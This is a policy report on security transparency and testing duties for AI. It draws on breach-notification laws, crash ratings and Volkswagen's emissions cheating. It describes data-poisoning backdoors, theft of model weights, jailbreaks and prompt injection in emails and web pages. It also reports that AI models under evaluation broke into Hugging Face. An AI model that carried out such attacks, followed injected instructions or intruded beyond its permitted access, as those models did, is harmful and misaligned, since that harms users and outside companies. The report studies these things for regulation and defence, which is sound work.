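# Transparency and Testing Requirements for the Security of AI Systems

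## What AI security rules are meant to fix

Transparency and testing requirements are legal obligations on companies that build or sell AI systems, meant to make those systems harder to attack. A transparency duty requires a company to disclose its security practices, test results or incidents to the public, customers or a regulator. A testing duty requires it to test a system, or have someone else test it, before or after release. Car makers, restaurants and companies that lose customer data have been subject to one or the other for years, and the European Union, China and several US states now apply them to AI. Security here means resistance to deliberate attack, theft and tampering. It is narrower than AI safety, which also covers failures that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot giving a bad answer to an honest medical question.

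### What there is to attack

Attackers can target a modern AI system at each stage of its development and use. The core of the system is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets these weights by training the model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. Companies build the model into products, increasingly as agents that read mail or web pages and act on what they find.

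Poisoning is an attack on training data, much of which comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can attempt it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes from scratch and added documents that each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model from 600 million to 13 billion weights learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model. The models tested are small by present standards, and gibberish is mild damage. But the number of planted examples,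 rather than their share, also determined whether the attack worked when the researchers poisoned a later training stage to make a model comply with harmful requests.

A model can be stolen by copying its weights. An employee who takes the weights on a drive can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field, led by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, states that this retraining takes relatively few examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, and others have made no public commitment.

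A jailbreak is an attack by a user on a running model. For example, a user might ask for instructions that the model refuses to give, then get them by asking for a scene in a novel that includes them. Developers have made jailbreaks harder but have not eliminated them.

Prompt injection is an attack on a system that reads outside material, and it usually harms the user. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes the flaw to combining untrusted input with instructions from a more trusted party. The model receives both as one stretch of text and may follow either. Criminals already try to exploit this. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and their human users (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing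 Emails*). Another firm, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

### The security baseline

The security baseline is the minimum protection against attack that every system in a class has. If nine out of ten suppliers improve their security, the average rises but the baseline may not, and attackers move to the tenth supplier.

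Raising the minimum level of AI security takes different policies from raising the highest level. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), grades protection in five security levels. The measures near the bottom of such a scale are well known (access controls, timely patching, logs that somebody reads), but some companies have not adopted them. A rule can list these measures and an inspector can check them. The British code of practice for AI security and the European standard that followed it take roughly this approach. At the top, where the attacker is a highly resourced state, some of the measures do not exist yet. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial service can fully simulate such an attacker in a test, and they cite estimates of 18 months to four years to develop hardware that would resist a physical attack by one. A checklist will not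 produce that kind of protection, so a government that wants it has to fund research and share intelligence with a handful of companies. Securing a leading developer's weights also does not protect a hospital whose chatbot follows instructions in incoming mail.

### Why the market may supply too little security

Sellers have enough reason to make secure products if customers want them and can recognise them. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers cannot recognise quality, bad products can drive out good ones. Suppose half the used cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000 and half are "lemons" worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer about $7,000. Owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice that the remaining cars are worse, and the price falls towards $4,000. Security fits this pattern well because a secure AI product and an insecure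 one look the same in a demonstration, so a developer that spends more on protection cannot charge for it. Gekker and colleagues report that organisations using other companies' AI cannot reliably assess how secure their suppliers are, and cite a World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them. The problem is worse for AI than for used cars because a developer may not know that someone has poisoned its model, whereas the owner of a lemon knows it is a lemon.

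Companies also have little reason to prevent security failures when the losses fall on outsiders. Economists call such losses externalities. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, compared fraud at cash machines across countries in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security Is Hard*. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered waves of fraud, while US banks spent less on security and had less fraud.

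An incident in July 2026 shows how such a loss can arise with AI, although the AI system was the intruder and not the target. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that models it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation but had to clean up after the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials.

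How far this argument applies to AI depends on the attack. It is weakest where the buyer is large, because a bank or a government department can refuse to sign until it has seen test results or run its own tests. Gekker and colleagues note that US federal agencies have begun to develop purchasing requirements tied to security assessments. Small customers benefit too, but only if the fix goes into a model that everyone shares rather than the bank's private installation. Theft of weights also hurts the developer, which loses an asset that may have cost billions, so its incentive to prevent theft is strong, though probably still too weak because it does not bear the harm that a thief does with the model. Jailbreaks are the opposite case, because the customer gains from a weak refusal and the likely victim has no part in the sale, so giving buyers more bargaining power will not correct the problem.

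### How a transparency duty could work

If a law requires developers to publish the results of attack tests, in which people or programs try to make a system fail as a real attacker would, buyers might press developers to fix the weaknesses. For this to work, buyers have to find the results, understand them and compare them across suppliers. Enough of them then have to switch, or threaten to, that the developer would lose more in sales than it would spend on repairs. Comparison is the step most likely to fail. If one developer reports that 2% of attacks succeeded when testers had ten attempts, and a rival reports 9% with a thousand attempts, a buyer cannot tell from those figures which product is safer.

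Court action does not depend on buyers looking closely at security. An injured customer can use a company's published description of its security practices to hold it to account, and people can learn from an incident notice that they have been injured. But the claimant must be able to trace a loss to the security failure, and the law must recognise that loss. Someone who is defrauded after five companies have leaked their details will have trouble showing which leak led to the fraud.

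A regulator can use disclosures to decide where to inspect and whom to fine, if it has staff who can understand technical filings and the legal power to act on them. It can also receive disclosures in confidence, which is useful because publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers.

Disclosure rules may also work through embarrassment inside the firm, even if no outsider reads the disclosure. An executive who must sign a public statement of how many employees can copy the model weights has to find out the number, and may not like it. The firm can then fix the problem before publication. But the statement has to be specific, because a general claim to take security seriously embarrasses nobody, and the person who signs it has to control a budget.

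Whichever of these routes disclosure takes, it also gives companies a reason to look less hard, because they must reveal what they find. This is one argument for requiring them to test as well.

### How a testing duty could work

At its simplest, a testing duty is meant to have testers find weaknesses so that engineers can fix them. Gekker and colleagues outline a process for this, with deadlines based on severity, such as two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four for high-priority ones, followed by a second test to verify the repair. This works only if a repair exists. Engineers can correct a badly configured server, but after a jailbreak the developer may only manage to block one wording while similar ones still get through.

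A product's release can also depend on passing a test. Someone must then set the pass mark before the results come in, and someone outside the sales department must have the power to refuse release. The test must also be able to detect the danger. A model with a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted would probably pass, because it behaves normally until it receives a phrase that the testers do not know.

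Finally, an authority can turn test results into a published rating. Buyers can then use the rating to compare products' security if every product is tested with the same attacks and the same effort. This works only while developers cannot raise their score without improving security.

### What one expert panel put first

That last worry is prominent in *AI Security Priorities*, the broadest recent attempt to rank what the field should do. Gekker and colleagues held five scoping interviews and drew up about 60 candidate projects. At a workshop, 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government, three from civil society) extended the list and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts scored the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts on each. They calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by effort, then dividing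 the result by the number of existing efforts plus one.

Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance. Specifications for top-tier attack tests ranked second in the published list of the most cost-effective projects. That list omits the auditing protocols because they already appear under importance, but their raw cost-effectiveness score was higher than that of the attack-test specifications (1.74 to 1.27). Only a shared library of security resources scored higher than the protocols.

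The exact rankings deserve little weight. The researchers converted the five-point scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. With at most 14 people scoring, if one participant had given the auditing protocols a 4 instead of a 5, the protocols' average would have fallen by more than six points and they would have dropped out of the top ten. The experts also disagreed more about both projects than about the average project.

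The paper also discloses a commercial interest at length. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells attack tests, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of the three are co-founders with equity. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias, which is a real safeguard. Still, the finding is that a small panel, convened partly by a company that sells assessments, thinks assessment is worth developing. The panel did not rank a legal duty to use it.

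Gekker and colleagues also give a warning that runs against that interest and is perhaps more useful. They write that without protocols that test real security outcomes, compliance risks becoming "a box-checking exercise" in which organisations improve their metrics but not their defences. They call for studies of whether different assessors reach the same result and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents.

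### How to tell whether a rule worked

Comparing the number of incidents before and after a rule takes effect is a misleading test of whether the rule works, because so much else changes in the meantime. Attackers get better tools, and developers improve their models for their own reasons. A disclosure law can also make recorded incidents rise because companies start to report them.

A difference-in-differences comparison removes part of this problem by using a group that the rule did not touch. Take two invented states. State A introduces a testing duty and State B does not, and researchers count serious incidents per 1,000 companies:

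| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (testing duty) | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| State B (no duty) | 36 | 30 | −6 |

Incidents fell by 12 in State A, which passed the law, and by 6 in State B, which did not. The estimated effect of the law is therefore (28 − 40) − (30 − 36) = −6, half the estimate from a before-and-after comparison of State A alone. The two states do not need to start at the same level, but this method relies on the assumption that, without the law, incidents in State A would have changed by as much as they did in State B. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can look for evidence by checking whether incidents in the two states changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

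Comparing incidents in State A, which has an AI security law, with incidents in State B, which does not, is particularly likely to understate what the law achieved. A developer that repairs its model to satisfy State A will normally sell the repaired model in State B too, so incidents fall in both. The comparison can also make a good law look harmful. If the law makes companies in State A report more incidents, the count rises there and not in State B. Researchers therefore prefer outcomes they can measure without the companies' own reports.

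Self-selection also makes voluntary schemes hard to evaluate. If companies that join a testing scheme suffer half as many break-ins as companies that stay out, the scheme may have caused the difference, or the joiners may already have been more careful and found the test an easy way to look good. Other companies may join after a bad year to repair their reputation. Their next year would probably have been better anyway, so the improvement may be wrongly attributed to the scheme. Following the same companies over time helps correct for fixed differences between them, but not for this kind of rebound. A legal threshold, such as a duty that begins at a certain revenue, allows a better comparison, because companies just above and just below it differ little except in the duty, provided they have not adjusted their size to avoid it. There may be hundreds of ordinary businesses on either side of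 such a threshold, but only one or two developers of the most capable AI models, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

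## Data breach notification laws in the United States

Data breach notification laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. California enacted the first in 2002, and by 2018 all 50 states had one. These laws give researchers far more to compare than AI regulation does, because states adopted them at different times and thousands of companies held data on both people who were covered and people who were not. Researchers have used this staggered adoption to test whether mandatory disclosure improves security. Their findings range from a significant reduction in breaches to no effect.

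### What companies must disclose

The California law passed partly because of a chance event. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, recounts that while the bill was before the legislature, hackers broke into a state data centre that held information about the legislators. The centre's managers did not tell the legislators for two months, and the bill then passed without a vote against it. This history helps researchers because it suggests that California was not reacting to a surge in identity theft that might have subsided anyway.

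California's breach notification law took effect in July 2003. It covers any business that operates in California and holds computerised personal information, such as a name together with a social security number. If an outsider obtains this information unencrypted, the business must tell every affected Californian "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". The customer's home state determines which law applies, so a shop in Oregon that loses Californians' data must notify them.

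Other states copied this template with variations, which *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) catalogues. Every state requires companies to notify the people affected. Some also require them to notify the state's attorney general, who can investigate and sue, or the credit reporting agencies, which can block new loans in a victim's name. Vermont gives companies 45 days to tell customers and 14 days to tell the attorney general, while most states set no fixed deadline. California has prescribed the headings of the notification letter since 2016, and Massachusetts forbids companies to tell customers how the breach happened. Most states excuse a company from notifying anyone if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to do harm, and most exempt encrypted data.

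### Identity theft

Notification laws could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who are notified can freeze their credit before a thief uses their details, and companies may protect data better to avoid having to send notifications. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated the combined effect using identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. It compared states with and without a law, using difference-in-differences, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%.

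Earlier versions of the study had found less. In a 2008 workshop draft, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) used data up to 2006 and reported no statistically significant effect. *State Data Breach Notification Laws* (2009), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, used data up to 2007 and put the average reduction at 2%. In a post that the blogger Dissent (2010) reproduced in *Recommended*, Romanosky later explained that the longer period had given companies time to adapt and perhaps led more consumers to act. This is plausible, since only 28 states had a law by the end of 2006, and 19 of those laws had been in force for a year or less. But the explanation suggests a steadily growing effect, and in a late manuscript of the 2011 paper, Romanosky and colleagues found a significant drop about 12 months after adoption and none at six or 18 months.

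The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The FTC complaints cover every kind of identity theft, including theft from stolen wallets and mail, and company breaches caused at most about 35% of the cases with a known source. If the laws reduced only those cases, a 6% fall in all complaints would mean breach-related thefts fell by about 17%. That seems like a large effect, given that many people ignore breach notices. Romanosky and colleagues cite an FTC survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

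*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) extended the comparison to 2019 and concluded that the laws do not work. Vaaler presented the figures at a conference in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working… But They Could* (2023). For 2005 to 2010, the two researchers also estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by about 5%. For 2005 to 2019, the estimated reduction was about 3% and no longer statistically significant. But its margin of error runs from a reduction of about 8% to an increase of about 2.5%, so it includes the 6.1% reduction found in the earlier study. The additional years also add little information, because all but five states had a law by the end of 2009, which left few states for comparison.

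Both teams used a form of difference-in-differences that can mislead when laws start at different times, because the comparison group for states that adopt a law later includes states that already have one. Suppose a law prevents two thefts per 100,000 people in its first year, four in its second and six in its third, and nothing else changes. When a late state adopts the law, its thefts fall by two per 100,000. Thefts also fall by two that year in a state that adopted earlier, because the effect of its law is still growing. The difference between the two changes is zero, so the late state's law appears to have no effect.

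Kesari used a newer method, staggered synthetic control, which compares adopting states only with states that have no law yet. For each adopting state, the researcher takes an average of those other states, weighted so that its identity theft rate matches the real state's as closely as possible in the years before adoption. The difference between the two rates after adoption is the estimated effect. Using FTC data going back to 2000, Kesari found that a basic notification law reduced reported identity theft by 5.6%.

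The three teams therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Their estimates for the full periods they studied range from 3% to 6%, and they mostly dispute whether an effect that small is distinguishable from chance.

### Which provisions help

Kesari's main contribution was to estimate the effects of individual provisions separately:

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
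| Any notification law | −5.6% |
| Notice required if encrypted data is stolen with its key | −11.5% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for telling customers | −9.3% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Customers' right to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

Notice seems to help more when it also reaches an organisation that can act on it. A credit agency can offer to block new accounts, and attorneys general can combine their cases, as they did in a $148 million settlement with Uber. The right to sue helps less, probably because customers struggle to prove a loss that a court will recognise.

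Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that reported identity theft rose in states that make companies disclose even breaches they consider harmless. This may be because people who receive many pointless letters stop reading them. The letters may instead only prompt more people to complain to the FTC, but Kesari doubts this because basic notification laws did not raise complaints. In *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, Thaw recommends nearly the opposite, that any risk threshold should carry a presumption in favour of notifying. A law could satisfy both by making companies report minor breaches to the regulator and only dangerous ones to customers, though nobody in this debate has tested that combination.

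Kesari's ranking is less certain than it appears. The table of results gives no margins of error, so the difference between 9.6% and 7.7% may be due to chance. The artificial twins match the real states much less closely for deadlines than for the other provisions. Improvements by national companies also reach other states, which shrinks the measured effect.

Kesari's results may also explain why Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws did no better than lenient ones. Romanosky and colleagues classed a law as strict if, among other things, it required notice without proof of likely harm and let customers sue. Kesari estimates that one of these two features reduces identity theft and the other increases it.

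### Counting breaches

Romanosky and colleagues looked for the effects of notification laws in identity theft complaints rather than breach counts, because the laws also change the share of breaches that become public. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year, of which 40 become public. The state passes a notification law, and companies improve their security enough to reduce breaches to 80. The law also raises the share that becomes public from 40% to 60%. The public count rises from 40 to 48, even though the law prevented a fifth of all breaches.

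The count can also be too low if companies put less effort into finding breaches they would have to disclose, a risk that Romanosky and colleagues raised in their 2008 draft.

Vaaler and Greenwood used breach counts from a database kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer organisation. They found no decrease in the number of breaches or of stolen records after states adopted a law. This held for small local companies as well as large ones, and for hacks as well as employees' mistakes. The estimates are imprecise, although Vaaler calls them precise. The margin of error runs from about 23% fewer breaches to 21% more, and from two-thirds fewer stolen records to five times as many. A 10% reduction in breaches could easily have gone undetected, even if the laws had not also increased reporting.

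Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, followed individual companies and found the opposite, with significantly fewer breaches after a law took effect. The reduction was larger in companies that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. More reporting cannot explain this result, since it would have raised the count, but less detection could. However, the study also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives who specialise in IT and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Neither change depends on how many breaches a company admits to, so they are better evidence of a real improvement than the count.

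### Software updates

Murciano-Goroff measured companies' security without relying on their reports, by checking how up to date their web server software was. Old versions often contain holes that attackers know about. A server usually sends its software version along with each web page it delivers, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, keeps these version numbers. Murciano-Goroff used them to trace when 213,810 US companies updated their servers between 2000 and 2018.

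The estimate for California's law comes from a much smaller group, 14,259 websites that ran Apache, a free web server, and belonged to restaurants, shops, nursing homes and other local businesses. A florist in Ohio is unlikely to have Californian customers, so the law should not have affected it. After California passed its law, local businesses there ran software that was about ten days newer than it would otherwise have been. The software was over 19 months old on average, so this is an improvement of 1.7%, or up to 2.7% if the servers that hid their version were up to date. Companies with more than 250 employees improved by around 7%. Murciano-Goroff detected no change among users of Microsoft's server, although its version numbers show only major upgrades.

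An improvement of ten days probably prevented few break-ins. Murciano-Goroff found that hackers were more likely to have broken into companies with older servers, but by that estimate, the odds of a break-in are only about 0.3% lower for companies whose software is 1.7% newer. The result also comes from a single state, so another change in California around 2003 could have produced it.

Another kind of disclosure had a much more visible effect in the same data. The announcement of a security flaw in Apache in July 2002 led many companies, inside and outside California, to install the latest version, and the average age of server software dropped sharply. Companies learned from the announcement what was wrong and how to fix it, whereas a breach notification law only requires them to disclose a breach if one occurs.

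Exemptions can also change what companies invest in. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, who found that companies encrypted more data in states that exempted encrypted data from notification. Encryption protects stolen data only if the thief does not also get the key. Kesari's largest estimated reduction, 11.5%, was for laws that remove the exemption when the key is stolen too. Legislators who want to reward a security measure should therefore specify what makes it effective.

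### Do customers punish a breached company?

Many supporters of notification laws assume that companies will protect data because they fear losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this assumption after a breach at Home Depot. In September 2014, a journalist revealed that criminals had been stealing customers' card details, and the company later put the total at 56 million cards. The study compared debit card sales at 302 stores for 20 weeks around the disclosure. Sales did not fall more at the 188 stores with a branch of the main competitor, Lowe's, within three miles, where angry customers could easily switch, than at the 114 stores without one.

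The margin of error is wide, however. Sales at the stores near a Lowe's could have fallen by as much as 16% relative to the others, or risen by as much as 19%. The estimate for visits is more precise, ranging from 5% fewer to 7% more. The study therefore rules out a large loss of customers but not a loss of a few per cent, which would still matter to a company with $83 billion in annual sales. Home Depot's customers also had little reason to leave, because US law puts much of the cost of card fraud on banks.

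Research on other breaches also points to small and temporary losses. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of a retailer that had a breach in only one of its several sales channels. Customers of that channel spent less there for a time, but many moved to the retailer's other channels. Investors also react weakly. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, by Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, cites a review that found an average short-term loss of 0.3% in share value, apart from a few catastrophic cases. The paper also cites evidence that companies announce breaches on busy news days, when fewer people will notice.

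Customers may fail to punish companies for data breaches partly because they cannot easily find out about them. Vaaler looked for official information about a 2021 incident that exposed data on about 3 million Volkswagen customers and prospective customers. Only 19 of the 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) had a searchable online archive of breaches. Some of these archives did not mention the incident, and one had a single line about it.

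Companies respond to breaches even if few customers leave. Bana and colleagues compared job advertisements before and after breaches and found that breached companies became two percentage points more likely to advertise cybersecurity jobs and about two points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff, who deal with the consequences of a breach rather than its cause. When a breach attracted more news coverage and online searches, hiring shifted towards security. This suggests that publicity matters, but the breaches that attract the most attention are often the most damaging and might have led to more security hiring anyway.

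Companies may benefit financially from investing in security before a breach happens. Bana and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Havakhor and others that links security investment to a lower cost of capital, the return that investors and lenders demand for financing a company. If investors accept lower returns from companies they consider secure, disclosure could influence managers even if no customers leave. But well-run companies may both invest more in security and borrow more cheaply, so the link does not prove that security investment lowers the cost of capital.

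### The 2023 rule for listed companies

The United States has no general federal breach notification law, only rules for particular sectors such as health care. In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock markets, adopted a disclosure rule for listed companies. As adopted, the rule requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must also describe each year how it manages security risks and who is responsible for them.

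This rule has the same weakness as state laws that exempt low-risk breaches, because the company decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. It will also be harder to evaluate than the state laws, because nearly all listed companies had to start reporting within about six months of each other, which leaves no comparison group like the states that waited until 2018. Share prices reacted weakly to earlier breaches, which suggests that investors alone will not put much pressure on companies. The annual description may have more effect if executives discover while writing it that nobody is in charge of security.

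### What carries over to AI incident reports

California's law on frontier AI developers already requires AI incident reports. Such reports should go to someone who can act on them, as breach notices to attorneys general and credit agencies do. If a prompt injection makes an AI agent leak a company's passwords, a quick report lets the company replace them, much as a credit freeze stops a thief from opening an account. Stolen model weights have no equivalent remedy, because the developer cannot cancel a copy that someone else is running.

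Lawyers may limit how much anyone learns from a breach report. After a 2019 breach affected more than 100 million Capital One customers, the bank hired a law firm, which hired the technical investigators. Vaaler points out that the investigators' reports went through the lawyers, who could edit them, and that legal privilege could shield the reports from regulators. Vaaler proposes new rules of evidence so that companies can investigate a breach without creating material for lawsuits against themselves. AI developers will have the same reason to route investigations through lawyers.

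It will be much harder to tell whether AI incident reporting works than whether breach notification laws do. Companies can overlook a data breach for months, as Home Depot did, but thieves usually steal personal data to use it, and victims then find loans they never took out. Their complaints give researchers a measure that does not depend on the breached company. Lenders' records may provide another. *Breached and Denied* (Pang and Vance, 2025) uses refused mortgage applications to study how breaches harm individuals.

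A successful prompt injection may not leave the kind of trace that a data breach does. An agent that forwards a confidential document because of a hidden instruction can appear to be working normally in the company's logs. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place and can use the copy in private. The number of reported incidents therefore depends on how hard each developer looks, and a careful developer may report more than a careless one. A regulator who treats a high number of reports as a sign of poor security would discourage developers from looking for incidents.

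Murciano-Goroff's approach offers a partial solution. Researchers could run the same attacks against publicly available AI products before and after a law takes effect, without asking the developers for anything. They would need to update the attacks as attackers' methods improve, and keep some secret so that developers could not simply block the known ones. This would measure resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, but not how well a developer protects its weights, which outsiders cannot test without the developer's permission.

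## Published test results for cars, diesel engines and restaurants

A breach notice reaches customers after the damage has happened, whereas crash tests, emissions tests and hygiene inspections produce results before anyone gets hurt. Publishing those results gives companies a reason to improve their products. These programs have a mixed record. US car safety standards have probably saved a great many lives. Volkswagen passed US emissions tests for years with diesel cars that emitted far more pollution on the road than the law allowed. A famous finding that restaurant grades cut food poisoning by a fifth was no longer supported when other researchers added more data.

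### Legal minimums and star ratings

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum safety standards for cars and publishes safety ratings. Its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards require every model, for example, to have seat belts and protect a crash-test dummy to a stated degree. Manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which began in the late 1970s, puts new models through harder tests and publishes the results, now as one to five stars. Early on, the programme crashed cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, while the legal standard used 30. Because crash energy rises with the square of speed, the rated test involved about 36% more energy.

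Euro NCAP, a European body backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has published star ratings for car safety since 1997 and makes its tests harder every few years. A manufacturer can sell a car with a bad rating if the car meets the legal minimum for safety. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when it was still on sale.

### Lives saved by safety standards

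NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the agency's standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. Such figures come from a model that works backwards from real crashes, because nobody can count deaths that did not happen. For example, if an air bag cuts the risk of death by 20% and 80 people die in cars that have one, then 100 would have died without it, so it saved 20 lives. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) makes such estimates for each technology, and they total 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012.

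Seat belts saved 329,715 of those lives, more than half, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Cars already had belts in 1968, but few people wore them, so much of the later gain came from laws and campaigns that persuaded people to use them. Similarly, an AI security feature that customers can leave switched off will protect few of them until something leads them to turn it on.

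It is also hard to separate what the rules achieved from what manufacturers would have done anyway. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) does this using the share of new cars that already had a technology just before NHTSA proposed to require it. If that share was 30% and later rose to 100%, the paper counts 30% as voluntary and credits the other 70% to the rule. This assumes that voluntary adoption would have stopped at 30%. If it would have reached 60% without a rule, the rule accounts for only 40%.

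Simons and colleagues use this method to attribute 63% of the benefits to the standards. The agency did not make this distinction in its announcement, and its figure of 860,000 appears to include lives saved by voluntary equipment.

The estimated benefits exceed the costs by so much that the standards look worthwhile even if they deserve much less credit for them. Simons and colleagues estimate that the safety equipment and the extra fuel needed to carry it cost about $1 trillion over 52 years. The average 2019 passenger car had $2,428 of this equipment. The researchers value the benefits at $17.3 trillion, most of which is the value they place on life and health. If they count only avoided economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work, the benefits are $3.7 trillion.

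### Crash ratings and redesigned cars

A crash rating is useful only if cars that do well in the test also protect people in real crashes. Kahane examined this in an earlier NHTSA study (1994) of head-on collisions between two cars of similar weight. Both drivers are in the same collision, so differences in how fast or carefully they usually drive cannot explain which one survives. Drivers of cars with good scores were about 20 to 25% less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor scores.

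Ratings can also change designs quickly. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour with only the outer quarter of its front, as when its corner strikes a tree. The impact bypasses the main structure that absorbs energy in a wider collision. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles within about four years, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

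But IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side. In 2016, it tested the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had a good rating on the driver's side. One performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, was poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened, so a passenger could have been thrown out.

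This is a measured case of designing to the test, in which a company improves what the test measures and neglects the rest. It is also good evidence that the test caused the redesigns, because manufacturers strengthening their cars for other reasons would probably have strengthened both sides. However, the sample is only seven vehicles, and the two sides performed similarly in three of them. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles sooner, since every car on the road has a driver.

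The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off but did much worse in crash tests on the passenger's side, so an inspector could not have found the problem by eye. IIHS suspects that their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only.

Other crash tests prevent this kind of lopsided design in two ways. Mays reported in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that IIHS picks the side at random in its roof-strength test, so manufacturers have to reinforce both. In an older test that hits 40% of the car's front, two of the small sport utility vehicles, including the RAV4, did well on both sides. Manufacturers sell the same designs in countries that drive on the left, which run that test with the driver on the other side.

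IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. Not all the models were the same as in 2016, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that manufacturers could fix the weakness once it affected their ratings.

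### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Designing to the test still gave the RAV4's driver a stronger car. Volkswagen's approach was worse, because it made its cars run clean only during emissions tests.

Regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with its wheels on rollers, while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds that manufacturers knew in advance. In a notice of violation in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how Volkswagen exploited this. Software in the engine's computer tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers speeds up and slows down for many minutes without anyone steering it, which hardly ever happens on a road. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength. Otherwise it weakened them, and the car emitted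 far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help form smog.

The discovery began with a small research contract. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how diesel cars that met strict US limits performed on the road. It gave West Virginia University about $69,000 to find out, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable equipment that analysed the exhaust as they drove. They took the cars through city streets, along highways and up a mountain road in California. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, also tested two of them in its laboratory. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre:

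| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
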